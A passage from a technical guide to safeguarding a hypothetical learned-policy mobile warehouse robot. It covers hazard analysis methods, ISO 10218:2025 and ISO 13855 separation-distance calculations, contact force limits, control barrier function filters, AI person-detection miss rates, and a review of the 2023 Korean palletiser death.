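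Engineers can stage intrusions to test for hazards found with the other methods. They clear people from the area and pull a dummy into the robot's path on a sled, first with the robot at low speed and then at full speed. The tests should include a kneeling dummy, an arm reaching past the rack, and a figure that steps out from behind a tote. A foam block on a remote-controlled cart can stand in for the forklift. Replaying the worst sequences from the adversarial simulation is especially useful, because it shows whether the real robot has the flaw seen in simulation. A dummy is an imperfect substitute for a person, since its surface may look different to the sensors and it never hesitates or jumps back.

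### What each method can find

Few studies count the hazards that different methods find. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) compares two methods on a medical robot. Robot experts and a safety analyst first listed hazards in a workshop. The analyst then applied HAZOP, a method that uses guide words such as "no", "more" or "late" to prompt questions about each step in a diagram. With HAZOP, the analyst found every hazard from the workshop and some new ones, including that the robot could get in the way of medical staff during an emergency. Finding the workshop hazards again proves little if the analyst remembered them, but the new ones are a gain. Analysing more diagrams did not always help. One hazard came up 11 times in one type of diagram, 13 times in a second and 32 times in a third.

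*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) tested STPA on software against two older methods: failure mode and effects analysis, which asks how each part could fail, and fault trees, which work backwards from an accident. People using STPA scored 12 per cent higher for effectiveness than those using failure mode analysis and 21 per cent higher than those using fault trees, but took 22 and 28 minutes longer on average, respectively. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) calls STPA arguably more effective than HAZOP for complex systems with learned parts, but this is a judgement that does not rest on a count.

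Huck compared detailed simulation with an abstract model, which lists the possible orders of events but ignores forces and exact timing. At the gearbox station, the model flagged 83 of 366 possible sequences as dangerous. Simulation confirmed 45 of them, while searches without the model found 11 dangerous sequences that the model had missed. With a light curtain added, the model flagged the same 83, but simulation confirmed only 13. Even so, using the model to choose what to simulate found more dangerous sequences than either random or guided search alone.

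No experiment has run all of these methods on one factory robot, so the following comparison rests partly on how they work.

| Method | Likely to find | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 12100 with checklists | Hazards familiar from earlier machines | Combinations, and anything without a precedent |
| STPA | Conflicts between people and devices that all work properly | Exact reach and timing; anyone missing from the diagram |
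| Adversarial simulation | Gaps in sensor coverage, late stops, awkward body positions | Anything the simulator does not represent |
| Watching shifts | Ordinary habits, obstacles and detours | Rare events, and what people avoid doing while someone watches |
| Maintenance interviews | Rare events, workarounds, work with the power on | Hazards that nobody has met yet, or that people won't admit to |
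| Staged intrusions | Differences between the real robot and the simulated one | Any situation that nobody thought to stage |

The invented robot's plant could start with STPA and the interviews, which are cheap and show who and what the simulation should include. The plant would then add each hazard to the ISO 12100 list for rating and record which methods found it and which missed it. This record is worth keeping because the overlap between independent searches is one of the few clues to how many hazards remain unseen.

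## Calculate fences, stopping distances and contact limits

Engineers will miss some hazards however hard they search, so a plant needs safeguards that still work when the robot behaves unexpectedly. A fence keeps people away from the robot, separation monitoring stops it before anyone can reach it, and force limiting keeps it slow enough that any contact stays within set limits. Engineers can calculate all of these without knowing how the policy makes decisions.

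### Why a safeguard need not understand the policy

Suppose a safety controller caps the invented robot's speed at 1.5 m/s and applies the brakes when a sensor detects a person. Whatever the policy commands in the meantime, the base can travel no further than

1.5 × 0.3 + 1.5² / (2 × 3) ≈ 0.83 m

after the moment of detection. The first part is the distance covered before the brakes engage, and the second is the braking distance. The result is the same for a well-trained policy and for one that steers straight at the person. It also survives a software update, provided the update leaves the safety controller and the brakes alone.

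Something other than the policy has to cap the robot's speed. OSHA advises that when safety depends on a speed limit, a safety function should monitor that the robot stays within it. A speeding penalty in the training reward would not count, because nothing enforces it once the robot is at work.

The arms need a limit too. If a hand can swing forward at 1 m/s relative to the base, it approaches a person at 2.5 m/s and covers 0.75 m before the brakes engage, instead of 0.45 m. The plant can add the extra 0.3 m to the separation distance, or the safety controller can hold the arms in while the base drives, as the calculations below assume.

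Safeguards of this kind matter more for learned policies than for programmed arms. Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute for factory automation, stated in June 2025 that nobody could yet guarantee, under the existing standards, that AI-generated movements are safe. The institute had an interest in saying so because it was promoting its own monitoring system. But the claim is plausible, since engineers cannot test a neural network on every combination of sensor readings, though they can measure how long the robot takes to stop.

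### What ISO 10218:2025 changed

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the application and the cell around it. The 2025 edition is the first major revision since 2011. Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, explains that the old edition required only a few safety functions, while the new one requires more than 20. She chairs the ISO working group behind the standard and works for the robot manufacturer Universal Robots. Many of the changes make explicit what careful readers could already infer from the old text.

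The new edition does not require a fence. A "robot cell" is an application with safeguards that protect people, and Nelson Shea notes that scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions can provide these safeguards. Part 2 (ISO, 2025) has separate clauses on speed monitoring, unexpected restarts and preventing people from becoming trapped inside the safeguarded space, which was how the Michigan die-casting operator died.

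The revision also incorporated ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share space with people, which contains the separation and contact formulas used below. According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), the new Part 2 keeps the contact limits unchanged but applies the term "collaborative" only to applications, because calling a robot collaborative encouraged the belief that some robots are safe by design. Even a light arm with rounded edges can injure someone if it is holding a knife.

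Part 1 now sorts robots into two classes. IBF Solutions, a firm that sells safety software, describes Class I robots as very weak machines that pose no significant hazard and so face lower requirements for their control systems. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, the standard specifies a test for the maximum force of a Class I robot. The invented 100 kg robot would almost certainly belong in Class II. The new cybersecurity requirements also matter here, because anyone who can change the speed cap can invalidate every distance calculated from it.

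Whether the standard fully covers a robot that drives around is less clear. A reader's comment under The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) quotes a definition that includes arms on a mobile platform, but adds that the standard doesn't cover the hazards of mobility. A comment is weak evidence, so the plant should check the scope in the standard itself. The plant may need a second standard for the invented robot's base.

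Nelson Shea expected the 2011 edition to lapse in spring 2027. Until then, a buyer should ask which edition a robot meets.

### Fences, gates and light curtains

A fence works if people cannot reach past it and neither can the robot. Mechanical stops or a safety function that limits the robot's position can shrink the space the robot can enter, so the fence can stand closer. The policy may still command a movement beyond that limit, but the robot won't complete it.

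If opening the gate cuts the power and the robot takes 0.8 seconds to stop, someone who walks in at 1.6 m/s will be 1.28 m inside the cell when the robot stops. The gate must therefore be at least that far from the robot's lane, or have a lock that holds it shut until the robot is at rest.

A light curtain replaces the fence with a row of light beams and stops the robot when something interrupts them. For a fixed detection zone, the current standard on positioning safeguards, ISO 13855:2024, uses the formula

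S = K × T + D + Z.

Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* explains the terms. K is the person's approach speed, T is the time from detection until the machine is safe, D is how far a body part can get past the device before it reacts, and Z covers measurement errors and similar allowances.

*3D detection zone* (2026), from the German association of statutory accident insurers (DGUV), works through an example for a camera system above a robot arm. With T at 0.3 seconds, the calculation allows 0.48 m for the person's movement. If the camera reliably detects only objects at least 70 mm thick, it may miss an arm, so the calculation adds 0.85 m for an outstretched arm. With another 0.12 m for errors and object size, the edge of the detection zone must be 1.45 m from the hazard. A camera that detects objects 55 mm thick can see the arm from the elbow up. Only the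 forearm and hand can then reach in undetected, so the distance drops to 0.97 m.

A person who has walked through a light curtain no longer interrupts it. ISO (2024) therefore requires further measures against an unexpected restart if a whole person fits inside the safeguarded space. If nothing else detects people inside, the restart button must also be out of their reach.

A floor scanner sweeps a laser beam across a horizontal area, either from a fixed point or from the robot itself. DGUV warns that people can get underneath a detection zone whose lower edge is more than 200 mm above the floor. A zone that high also misses the legs of someone lying down to look under the rack.

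### The separation distance, term by term

The invented robot in its aisle has no fence, so its scanner's detection zone has to travel with it. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes the usual arrangement of three areas around a robot: it runs at full speed while people are in the outer area, slows when they enter the middle one, and stops when they enter the inner one. ISO/TS 15066 gives the minimum distance at which stopping must begin:

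S = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z.

| Term | What it stands for | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sₕ | The person's movement until the robot is at rest | 1.6 × (0.3 + 0.5) | 1.28 m |
| Sᵣ | The robot's movement before the brakes engage | 1.5 × 0.3 | 0.45 m |
| Sₛ | The robot's movement while braking | 1.5² / (2 × 3) | 0.375 m |
| C | How far a person can reach past the edge of the zone undetected | Outstretched arm | 0.85 m |
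| Z | Errors in the measured positions of person and robot | Assumed | 0.20 m |
| **S** | **Separation distance** | | **about 3.16 m** |

The person's movement is the largest term, and it depends on the robot's stopping time. When a robot takes longer to stop, both it and the person travel further.

ISO 13855:2024 now has its own formula for moving machines, which Pilz sets out. It adds a term for how far the hazard itself moves:

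v₀T − (d/2)tₘ² + (a/2)tᵣ² = 1.5 × 0.8 − (3/2) × 0.5² + 0 ≈ 0.83 m.

Here v₀ is the starting speed, d the deceleration, tₘ the braking time, a any acceleration before the brakes engage, and tᵣ the reaction time. The result matches the sum of Sᵣ and Sₛ. The acceleration is zero because the robot is already at its top speed, but a robot that detects somebody while still speeding up needs more room to stop.

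The calculation has to use the weakest braking the plant expects. On the damp patch, where the robot slows at only 2 m/s², braking takes 0.75 seconds and the separation distance grows to about 3.74 m. If the plant can't keep the floor dry, 3.16 m is too short.

Near the end of a rack, the robot may see only 2 m ahead. To find the speed v at which 2 m is enough, put v into the formula in place of 1.5:

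1.6 × (0.3 + v/3) + 0.3v + v²/6 + 1.05 = 2.

This simplifies to v² + 5v − 2.82 = 0, which gives v ≈ 0.51 m/s, a third of full speed. Even when the robot is barely moving, the formula requires a distance of 1.53 m, because the person keeps walking during the reaction time and might be reaching forward. If somebody can appear closer than that, the robot must already be standing still.

### What the constants assume about people

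The walking speed of 1.6 m/s is still current. ISO describes its approach speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience". They do not cover running, jumping or falling, and they apply only to people aged 14 or over.

An assembler who runs at 4 m/s covers 3.2 m while the robot stops, which raises the full-speed distance to about 5.1 m. If the plant set the zone for walkers, the runner's body could meet the robot after about 0.55 seconds, with the robot still moving at roughly 0.7 m/s. A rule against running may be reasonable, but the plant then relies on assemblers to obey it even when they are rushing to a late break, whereas the calculation appears to rely on a device.

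The reach allowance of 0.85 m is right for an upright detection zone that cannot reliably detect an arm. For a horizontal zone, DGUV gives up to 1.2 m, because a person can bend forward over it with an outstretched arm. Many mobile robots use a horizontal zone near the floor.

| Detection zone | Reach allowance | Distance at 1.5 m/s | Permitted speed with a 2 m view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, detects objects 55 mm thick | 0.39 m | 2.69 m | 0.94 m/s |
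| Upright, too coarse to detect an arm | 0.85 m | 3.16 m | 0.51 m/s |
| Horizontal, near the floor | up to 1.20 m | up to 3.51 m | as low as 0.14 m/s |

The extra 35 cm of reach adds only 11 per cent to the distance in the open, but it cuts the permitted speed at the end of the rack by almost three-quarters. An engineer who copied 0.85 m from an example with a light curtain would let the robot drive there at more than three times the permitted speed.

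These distances are also large compared with real walkways. Most walkways in the Amazon studies were 1.2 to 1.8 m wide, so nobody could pass the robot there without making it stop.

People adjust their behavior once they know where a detection zone is. DGUV's researchers simulated an assembly job in virtual reality and found that operators differed widely in how they did this. Cautious operators kept extra distance from the edge of the zone, while others took the most efficient route and accepted that they would sometimes trigger the safeguard, provided they lost little output. Floor markings alone were not always enough to guide people, but markings combined with a warning area worked well. Entering the zone is not dangerous in itself, because the calculation allows for it, but managers who see frequent stops will be tempted to shrink the zone.

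### Shorter distances and Fraunhofer's projected line

Better measurement and faster stopping can both reduce the distance. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a distance of 0.236 m for a collaborative arm that reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in 0.1 seconds. That figure leaves out the person's reach and the error in their measured position. It also assumes a stopping distance of 0.05 m, although an arm that slows evenly from 5 m/s to rest in 0.1 seconds travels 0.25 m. Correcting the stopping distance and adding the person's reach gives about 1.29 m.

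A more ambitious method recalculates the distance continuously. The software works out everywhere the robot could reach before stopping and everywhere the person could reach in the same time, and intervenes if the two areas might overlap. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that such methods let a robot arm keep working with a person only about 0.2 m away. These methods need to measure the person's position and posture continuously, so they depend heavily on the detection system.

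Fraunhofer's PARU uses a projector to draw a line of light around the robot and the part it is about to pick up, at the distance given by the ISO/TS 15066 formula. The line moves with the robot. Two cameras film the line, and software compares their images with the expected images. If a hand or foot breaks the line, the images no longer match and the robot slows or stops. If a camera or the projector fails, the system switches off.

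PARU suits learned policies because it reacts to the robot's current state, regardless of which program is controlling the robot. It also doesn't have to recognise that the object breaking the line is a person, which avoids some of the problems of AI-based detection. Workers can see the boundary, and the projection can also show where the robot will go next.

Fraunhofer, which developed PARU, claims that no other system allows a smaller distance within the standards while needing so little space, because its cameras detect even fingers. The institute does not publish measured distances with this claim. Under DGUV's formula, a detection capability of 40 mm gives a reach allowance of about 0.21 m, which would reduce the invented robot's distance from 3.16 m to 2.51 m. The rest of that distance comes from walking and braking, which no camera can shorten. The projector and cameras also need a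 clear view of the whole line, so PARU looks easier to install at the rack than along the entire aisle.

### How fast may the robot be when it touches someone?

Force limiting allows contact but restricts how hard it can be. Zanella and colleagues derive the speed limit by modelling the robot and the body part as two masses connected by a spring that represents the soft tissue.

1. The robot, with mass m_R, arrives at speed v. The body part, with mass m_H, is at rest.
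2. The tissue compresses until both masses move at the same speed. At that moment the force is at its peak.
3. The kinetic energy lost up to then is ½μv², where μ is the *reduced mass*, m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H).
4. The compressed tissue has stored this energy, which for a spring of stiffness k equals F²/(2k).

If F is the highest permitted force, setting the two energies equal gives the permitted speed:

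v = F / √(μk).

For a chest, the table in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) gives a force limit of 140 N, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and a mass of 40 kg. The 140 N applies to sustained pressure. For contact shorter than half a second, the specification doubles it to 280 N. With the 100 kg robot,

μ = 100 × 40 / 140 ≈ 28.6 kg, and v = 280 / √(28.6 × 25,000) ≈ 0.33 m/s.

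At its full 1.5 m/s, the same model predicts a peak force of about 1,270 N, four and a half times the limit.

The force limits come mainly from a study at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed a measuring instrument slowly against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure became painful. The limits therefore mark the onset of pain, which should come well before injury. The doubling for brief contact rests on other biomechanical evidence. ISO/TS 15066 states that the data are limited and may need revision. Fraunhofer has since tested more than 100 people with a pendulum that reproduces impacts and clamping, and uses the results in its planning software.

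The masses are estimates too. Zanella and colleagues explain that each one represents how much of the body takes part in the collision. A forearm weighs about 1.4 kg but counts as 2 kg, because the upper arm and shoulder move with it. Legs count as the full 75 kg of the body, because a standing person cannot pull them back. The invented robot's base will often hit legs first. Changing only the mass to 75 kg would lower the speed limit from 0.33 to 0.27 m/s, but the plant would also have to use the leg's force and stiffness values.

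The robot's weight has a limited effect on the speed allowed for contact with the chest. For a fixed arm, ISO/TS 15066 counts half of the moving mass plus the load, but the whole of the invented robot moves when it drives, so its full mass counts. Counting 50 kg instead would raise the limit to only 0.38 m/s, and an infinitely heavy robot would be allowed 0.28 m/s. A chest that is free to move gives way, so beyond a certain point extra weight adds little to the peak force.

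The result changes if the person cannot move back. Suppose the robot presses an assembler against the rack. Zanella and colleagues recommend treating the body as immovable, so that the reduced mass becomes the robot's full 100 kg, and using the lower limit of 140 N:

v = 140 / √(100 × 25,000) ≈ 0.09 m/s.

They point out that ISO/TS 15066 lowers the force limit for trapped people but does not change the masses in its formula. The robot must also stop pushing. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) applies a 280 N limit to the first half-second after impact and a 140 N limit after that. The Michigan robot would have failed that requirement at any speed, because it kept pressing on the operator's chest.

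The formula uses the *relative* speed of the robot and the person, so the 0.33 m/s limit applies to a person who is standing still. Someone who walks into a parked robot at 1.6 m/s exceeds it. No speed is acceptable for contact with the face, temples or throat, which OSHA says applications should prevent. When a worker kneels in the aisle, all three are at the height of the robot's base or its tote.

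The shape of the contact also matters, because the corner of a tote concentrates force on a small area and can cause pain at a force that would be painless from a flat panel. Zanella and colleagues argue that doubling the contact area from 1 to 2 cm² would allow twice the speed. That is risky advice for a plant, because OSHA's manual treats force and pressure as separate limits, and a larger area helps meet only the pressure limit.

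Because of these simplifications, OSHA wants the force and pressure of each expected contact measured before the robot goes into service. Padding can help. In the soft-skin experiments, predictions were more accurate overall when the formula included the skin's softness.

### The cost in speed and floor space

Suppose the invented robot drives 24 m on each round trip and spends 30 seconds loading and unloading. If we ignore the time it takes to speed up and slow down, each safeguard allows the following output:

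| Safeguard | Driving speed | Space it needs | Round trips per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence with interlocked gate | 1.5 m/s | The whole lane, closed to people | 78 |
| Separation monitoring, clear view | 1.5 m/s | 3.16 m on every side, about 31 m² | 78 if nobody comes near |
| Separation monitoring, 2 m view | 0.5 m/s | 2 m on every side, about 13 m² | 46 |
| Force limiting, chest free to move | 0.33 m/s | None | 35 |
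| Force limiting, chest against a rack | 0.09 m/s | None | 12 |

The area calculations assume the robot is a point, so the real areas are larger. Allowing for runners would raise the 31 m² to about 81 m², which is more space than many aisles have. The number of trips also falls quickly from 78 in a busy aisle. A pedestrian who walks straight through the middle of the zone takes about 4 seconds to cross it, so 100 pedestrians an hour would hold the robot up for more than six minutes, plus the time to start again.

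Many plants combine the methods, according to OSHA. The robot runs fast while nobody is near and slows to a permissible contact speed when somebody approaches. For the invented robot, slowing to 0.33 m/s instead of stopping only shortens the separation distance from 3.16 m to about 2.96 m. The main gain is that the robot can keep working while people are close. That gain disappears wherever the robot could trap someone against the rack or reach the head of somebody kneeling.

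The plant can also vary the speed along the route. If the view is restricted on only 6 m of the 24 m, the robot can drive that stretch at 0.5 m/s and the rest at 1.5 m/s, and complete about 67 trips an hour. The safety controller has to enforce the slow stretch, since the policy may not slow down by itself. Removing the last few shelves so that the robot can see 3.16 m ahead would recover the other 11 trips and make the robot easier for people to see.

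## Check the software that detects people and vetoes commands

All the stopping distances calculated for the invented robot start from the moment a sensor detects somebody. If the software misses that person, the robot crosses the aisle at 1.5 m/s without stopping, even though its brakes work. The plant therefore has to check both the software that detects people and the software that acts on the result.

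### Four layers between the camera and the wheels

Suppose the invented robot has cameras as well as its laser scanner. There are then four layers between a camera image and a movement, and each can fail even when nothing is broken.

| Layer | Job | Failure with every part in working order |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Proposes a speed for the base and movements for the arms | Proposes a path through a person |
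| Person detector | Finds people in the camera images and estimates where they are | Misses somebody, or puts them in the wrong place |
| Command filter | Checks each proposed movement, and changes or refuses unsafe ones | Calculates correctly from a wrong position |
| Safety controller | Caps the speed and applies the brakes | Never receives a signal that a person is there |

According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of the Digit robot at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company later added a dedicated safety computer that could step in if the main control system had a software bug or made a bad decision. Agility did not think even this was enough to guarantee the safety of people nearby, and it keeps every Digit it has deployed behind physical barriers.

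Suppliers stress that the last safety layer is separate from the AI. Jenny Shern, who runs the robot-controller firm NexCOBOT, says in Automation World's *More Skilled, More Ubiquitous & More Safe* that the safety functions operate independently and monitor the system continuously. This is good practice, but the safety controller may still depend on the AI for information. If it relies on the AI detector for its "person present" signal, it will not brake for anyone the detector misses.

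A laser scanner avoids this problem because it measures the distance to whatever reflects its beam and doesn't have to recognise anything. It also stops the robot for pallets and torn wrapping. Firms want AI detection mainly because a robot that can tell a person from a pallet stops less often.

### A command filter in one dimension

Many command filters use a *control barrier function*, written h. Engineers choose h so that it is zero or positive in every state they count as safe and negative in the others. The filter then limits how fast h may fall:

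dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. Far from danger h is large and may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall also approaches zero, so h never crosses it. To qualify as a control barrier function, h must leave the robot at least one command that obeys the rule in every safe state.

Suppose the invented robot drives straight at a person who is standing still, and the engineers want to keep at least 0.5 m between them. If d is the distance and v the robot's speed, then

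h = d − 0.5 and dh/dt = −v.

With α = 1 per second, the rule becomes v ≤ d − 0.5. The robot may drive at its full 1.5 m/s until it is 2 m away. At 1.5 m it may drive at 1 m/s, and at 0.5 m it must stand still. If the policy outputs 1.2 m/s where the limit is 1 m/s, the filter sends 1 m/s to the wheels. On an open floor the calculation has more dimensions, and the filter usually picks the permitted command closest to the policy's output.

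The choice of α depends on the brakes. If the robot follows the rule exactly, it slows at a rate of αv, which is at most 1.5 m/s² here. The brakes can achieve that even on the damp patch, where their limit is 2 m/s². With α = 2, the robot could stay at full speed until 1.25 m, but it would then need to slow at 3 m/s², the limit on a dry floor, so on the damp patch it could not brake hard enough to satisfy the filter.

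The rule also has to include the person's movement. If somebody walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, h falls at v + 1.6, and the rule becomes v ≤ d − 0.5 − 1.6. Below 2.1 m the permitted speed is negative, so the robot has to back away, which it cannot do if there is a wall behind it. A filter written for people who stand still leaves out the 1.6. Kim and colleagues describe safe control and similar methods as rigorous tools "under modeled dynamics", and that condition fails when a person walks but the model assumes they are standing still.

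### The same example with a wrong position

Now suppose the person stands still but the detector makes a mistake. A single-camera detector often estimates distance from the point where the feet meet the floor, so a tote that hides someone's feet can make the person appear 1 m further away than they are. An overloaded vision computer could instead deliver positions one second late. The table shows how fast the robot drives when the policy always commands full speed.

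| True distance | Correct position | Position 1 m too far | Position 1 s late | Person missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Contact | never | 0.5 m/s | 0.87 m/s | 1.5 m/s |

The robot should start slowing when the person is 2 m away, but the late position still shows them at 3.5 m. By the time it shows 2 m, the person is 0.5 m away, and the robot hits them about 0.4 seconds later. All three collisions are faster than the 0.33 m/s that the contact formula allowed for a chest that is free to move.

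The filter's own records would show nothing wrong. In the first two faulty cases, its calculated value of h is still positive at impact, and in the third it has no person to calculate h for. The mathematics is still correct, but it guarantees only that the robot keeps its distance from the *estimated* position. Engineers have to show separately that the estimate is good.

Engineers can allow for errors that have a known limit. If the position is never off by more than 1 m, they can raise the margin from 0.5 m to 1.5 m. A short delay may do no harm. With α = 1 and a stationary person, the filter still keeps the robot far enough away if the whole delay from measurement to braking is 0.3 seconds. The software can also timestamp every reading and stop the robot when the readings get too old. But a larger margin doesn't help when the software misses a person, because there is no position to add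 the margin to.

### How AI detection misses people

An AI person detector is typically a neural network trained on images with the people marked. For each new image, it outputs boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software counts a box as a person if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the software detect more people, but it also misclassifies more coats and pallets as people, which causes the robot to stop unnecessarily.

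Some people are hard to detect because they are mostly hidden. NVIDIA's *Robot Safety* acknowledges that walls, loads, workers and vehicles limit what onboard sensors can see. The invented robot also obstructs its own view whenever it raises a tote in front of a camera.

A detector can also miss people because of their posture. A network learns what people look like from its training images, and most pictures of people at work show them standing or walking. The dock coordinator who died in Washington State was bending or kneeling under the forks. Even with a clear view of him, a detector could have given him a low confidence score.

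An average success rate can hide a detector's failures in uncommon situations. Suppose engineers test the detector on 10,000 encounters, of which 100 involve a kneeling person, and it finds everyone who is upright but only 60 of those kneeling. Its overall success rate is 99.6 per cent, even though it misses 40 per cent of kneeling people. The plant needs a separate figure for each posture and lighting condition on its list, and for each kind of partial view, such as an arm reaching past the rack.

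Like other sensor errors, misses tend to persist from one reading to the next. At ten images a second, a person who kneels behind a tote is still there for the next four images, so the detector may miss all five. If misses were independent, a detector that misses a person in 1 image out of 20 would miss five in a row only about once in three million sequences. Because misses persist, the real rate is likely to be higher.

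A second detector has the same weakness. Two detectors that each miss 1 person in 1,000 would both miss the same person once in a million encounters if their errors were independent. But if the second misses 10 per cent of the people the first misses, both fail once in 10,000 encounters, a hundred times as often. The errors of two networks could easily be that closely linked if the networks were trained on the same images or received their input through the same dirty lens. A laser scanner is a better second detector to pair with a camera because poor lighting does not affect it, although a raised tote can block both.

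### Did a robot mistake a man for a box?

In November 2023, news outlets around the world reported that a robot in South Korea had killed a man after mistaking him for a box of vegetables. People often cite the case as an example of AI misjudging a scene, but the evidence for that interpretation is poor.

The reports agree on the main facts. The man, a robotics company employee in his forties, was checking a robot that lifted boxes onto pallets at a bell pepper packing plant in Goseong. On the evening of 7 November, the robot's arm pressed him against a conveyor belt, and he died of head and chest injuries.

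The claim that the sensor mistook the man for a box comes from the first day's news reports. The Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* reported that police believed this had happened. The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023) gave a similar account, citing the police through two news agencies.

A day later, the police account had changed. The head of the investigation told reporters that the machine was not an advanced AI robot and only moved boxes onto pallets, according to The Star's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023). A second officer, who spoke anonymously, said security video showed the man near the robot holding a box, which had probably triggered the robot. He said it was "clearly not" a case of a robot confusing a human with a box. CBS News reported the same statements in *Industrial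 robot crushes worker to death* (2023).

The later account is more convincing because it refers to video and explains what triggered the arm. According to that account, the sensor was meant to detect boxes and correctly detected one. Nothing in the reports suggests that the robot had any function for detecting people, so it could not have confused people with boxes.

These reports predate any findings on the cause. Police thought human error more likely than a machine fault, but they were still investigating possible defects. According to TechInformed, a plant official told reporters that a workflow change had made testing necessary. The Independent's *South Korea robot crushes man to death* adds that sensor problems had already delayed a test planned for 6 November by two days. The man therefore seems to have died the evening before the new date, while working within reach of a robot with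 a known sensor problem. The reports do not explain why the robot had power at the time.

An earlier death in Australia looks very similar, though whether the robot recognised a person was not at issue. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Worker fatally injured by a robot palletiser* (2013) describes a machine operator at a fertiliser factory who entered a fenced area with the robot's power on. He accidentally activated a light sensor, and the arm trapped him against steel rollers. The perimeter fence had a gap that people could squeeze through without triggering any safety device.

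Both cases show that a sensor installed to start a task does not protect a person who triggers it. In the invented robot, the camera that locates totes on the rack is such a sensor, so the plant should not count it as a safeguard. Neither case is evidence of how well AI detects people.

### The required failure rate and what a test can show

Engineers grade a safety function by how often it may fail dangerously. Two widely used grades, performance level d in the machinery standard ISO 13849 and safety integrity level (SIL) 2 in the general standard IEC 61508, allow at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. SIL 3 allows at most one in ten million hours.

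These rates mainly describe random breakdowns, such as a failed chip or a broken wire, and manufacturers can calculate them from component data. For design mistakes, such as a network that overlooks a kneeling worker while its hardware works properly, the standards prescribe a careful development process instead of a failure rate.

That makes it easy to misread a product's safety grade. NVIDIA states that the hardware of its IGX Thor robot computer is compatible with SIL 2 for random failures, and that a separate safety processor inside it reaches SIL 3. These claims are about the computer, so a buyer can't use them to judge how often a detector running on it will miss someone.

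Tests of the detector itself fall far short of one in a million. Suppose it passes 10,000 staged encounters without a miss. If its true miss rate were 3 in 10,000, a flawless test would still have a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − 0.0003)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The test therefore cannot confidently rule out a miss rate of 3 in 10,000. If the hypothetical robot relies on the detector to spot ten people an hour, that rate means 0.003 misses an hour, or one about every 330 hours. This is 3,000 times the permitted rate.

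The comparison overstates the risk because a miss does not always lead to harm. The person may step aside, or the scanner may stop the robot. But to bring 0.003 down to one in a million, something other than the software would have to prevent harm in all but 1 of every 3,000 misses. The calculation also assumes that the staged encounters resemble real ones, which favors the software. Ten thousand encounters with upright dummies are very weak evidence about how well it detects people who kneel.

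### ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification still in progress

Existing safety standards leave a gap here, and ISO/IEC TS 22440 is an attempt to fill it. Its predecessor, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is a technical report, which describes methods and risks. The first part of TS 22440 is to contain requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a summary from the German standards institute, it will cover three uses of AI, and all three occur in the example plant:

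- AI inside a safety function, such as a person detector that triggers the brakes
- a conventional safety function that guards an AI system, such as the speed cap on the learned policy
- AI that helps to design or check safety functions, such as the trained virtual worker that searches for accidents

The second use is much the easiest to defend, because the engineers can treat the policy as unreliable and test only the conventional part.

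The specification was unfinished in 2026. The listing for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* shows that the third part, which contains examples, was a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April. NVIDIA still called the specification "upcoming" when it launched its robot safety system in June. A supplier who claims full compliance should therefore be able to say which draft they mean.

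Firms that will have to meet the requirements are helping to write them. NVIDIA says it leads the work on TS 22440, and Agility Robotics contributes to it. This is normal for technical standards, which need people who know the technology, but it gives buyers a reason to check what numerical requirements the final text contains. Agility Robotics argues that developers should measure how well the AI performs and when it fails, and should keep monitoring it after deployment for new conditions and declining performance. Both principles would help the invented plant, but neither specifies an acceptable miss rate.

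### What NVIDIA claims for Halos

NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics on 22 June as the industry's first "full-stack" safety system for robots, one that includes the computer, the operating software and the safety applications. Agility Robotics, the first robot maker to adopt parts of it, plans to run person detection on them in the next generation of its Digit robot, so that Digit can work outside its barriers. The description that follows is NVIDIA's own.

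The most relevant application uses cameras mounted around the building, which can see behind a rack or load that blocks the robot's own view. According to NVIDIA, AI software tracks people and vehicles in the camera images and reports events, such as a worker entering a marked area. A second program combines the reports from several cameras, discards any that arrive too late and passes on those with high enough confidence. A simple decision program on the separate safety processor then stops the robot, changes its speed or temporarily switches off its onboard safety functions.

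NVIDIA gives an example of that last option, in which an autonomous forklift loads a trailer and its onboard sensors repeatedly misclassify the walls and cargo as obstacles. When the cameras detect nobody in the loading area, the system mutes the onboard safety functions so that the forklift can work at full speed. When a worker enters, the system switches them on again. NVIDIA concludes that safety and productivity "are no longer in tension".

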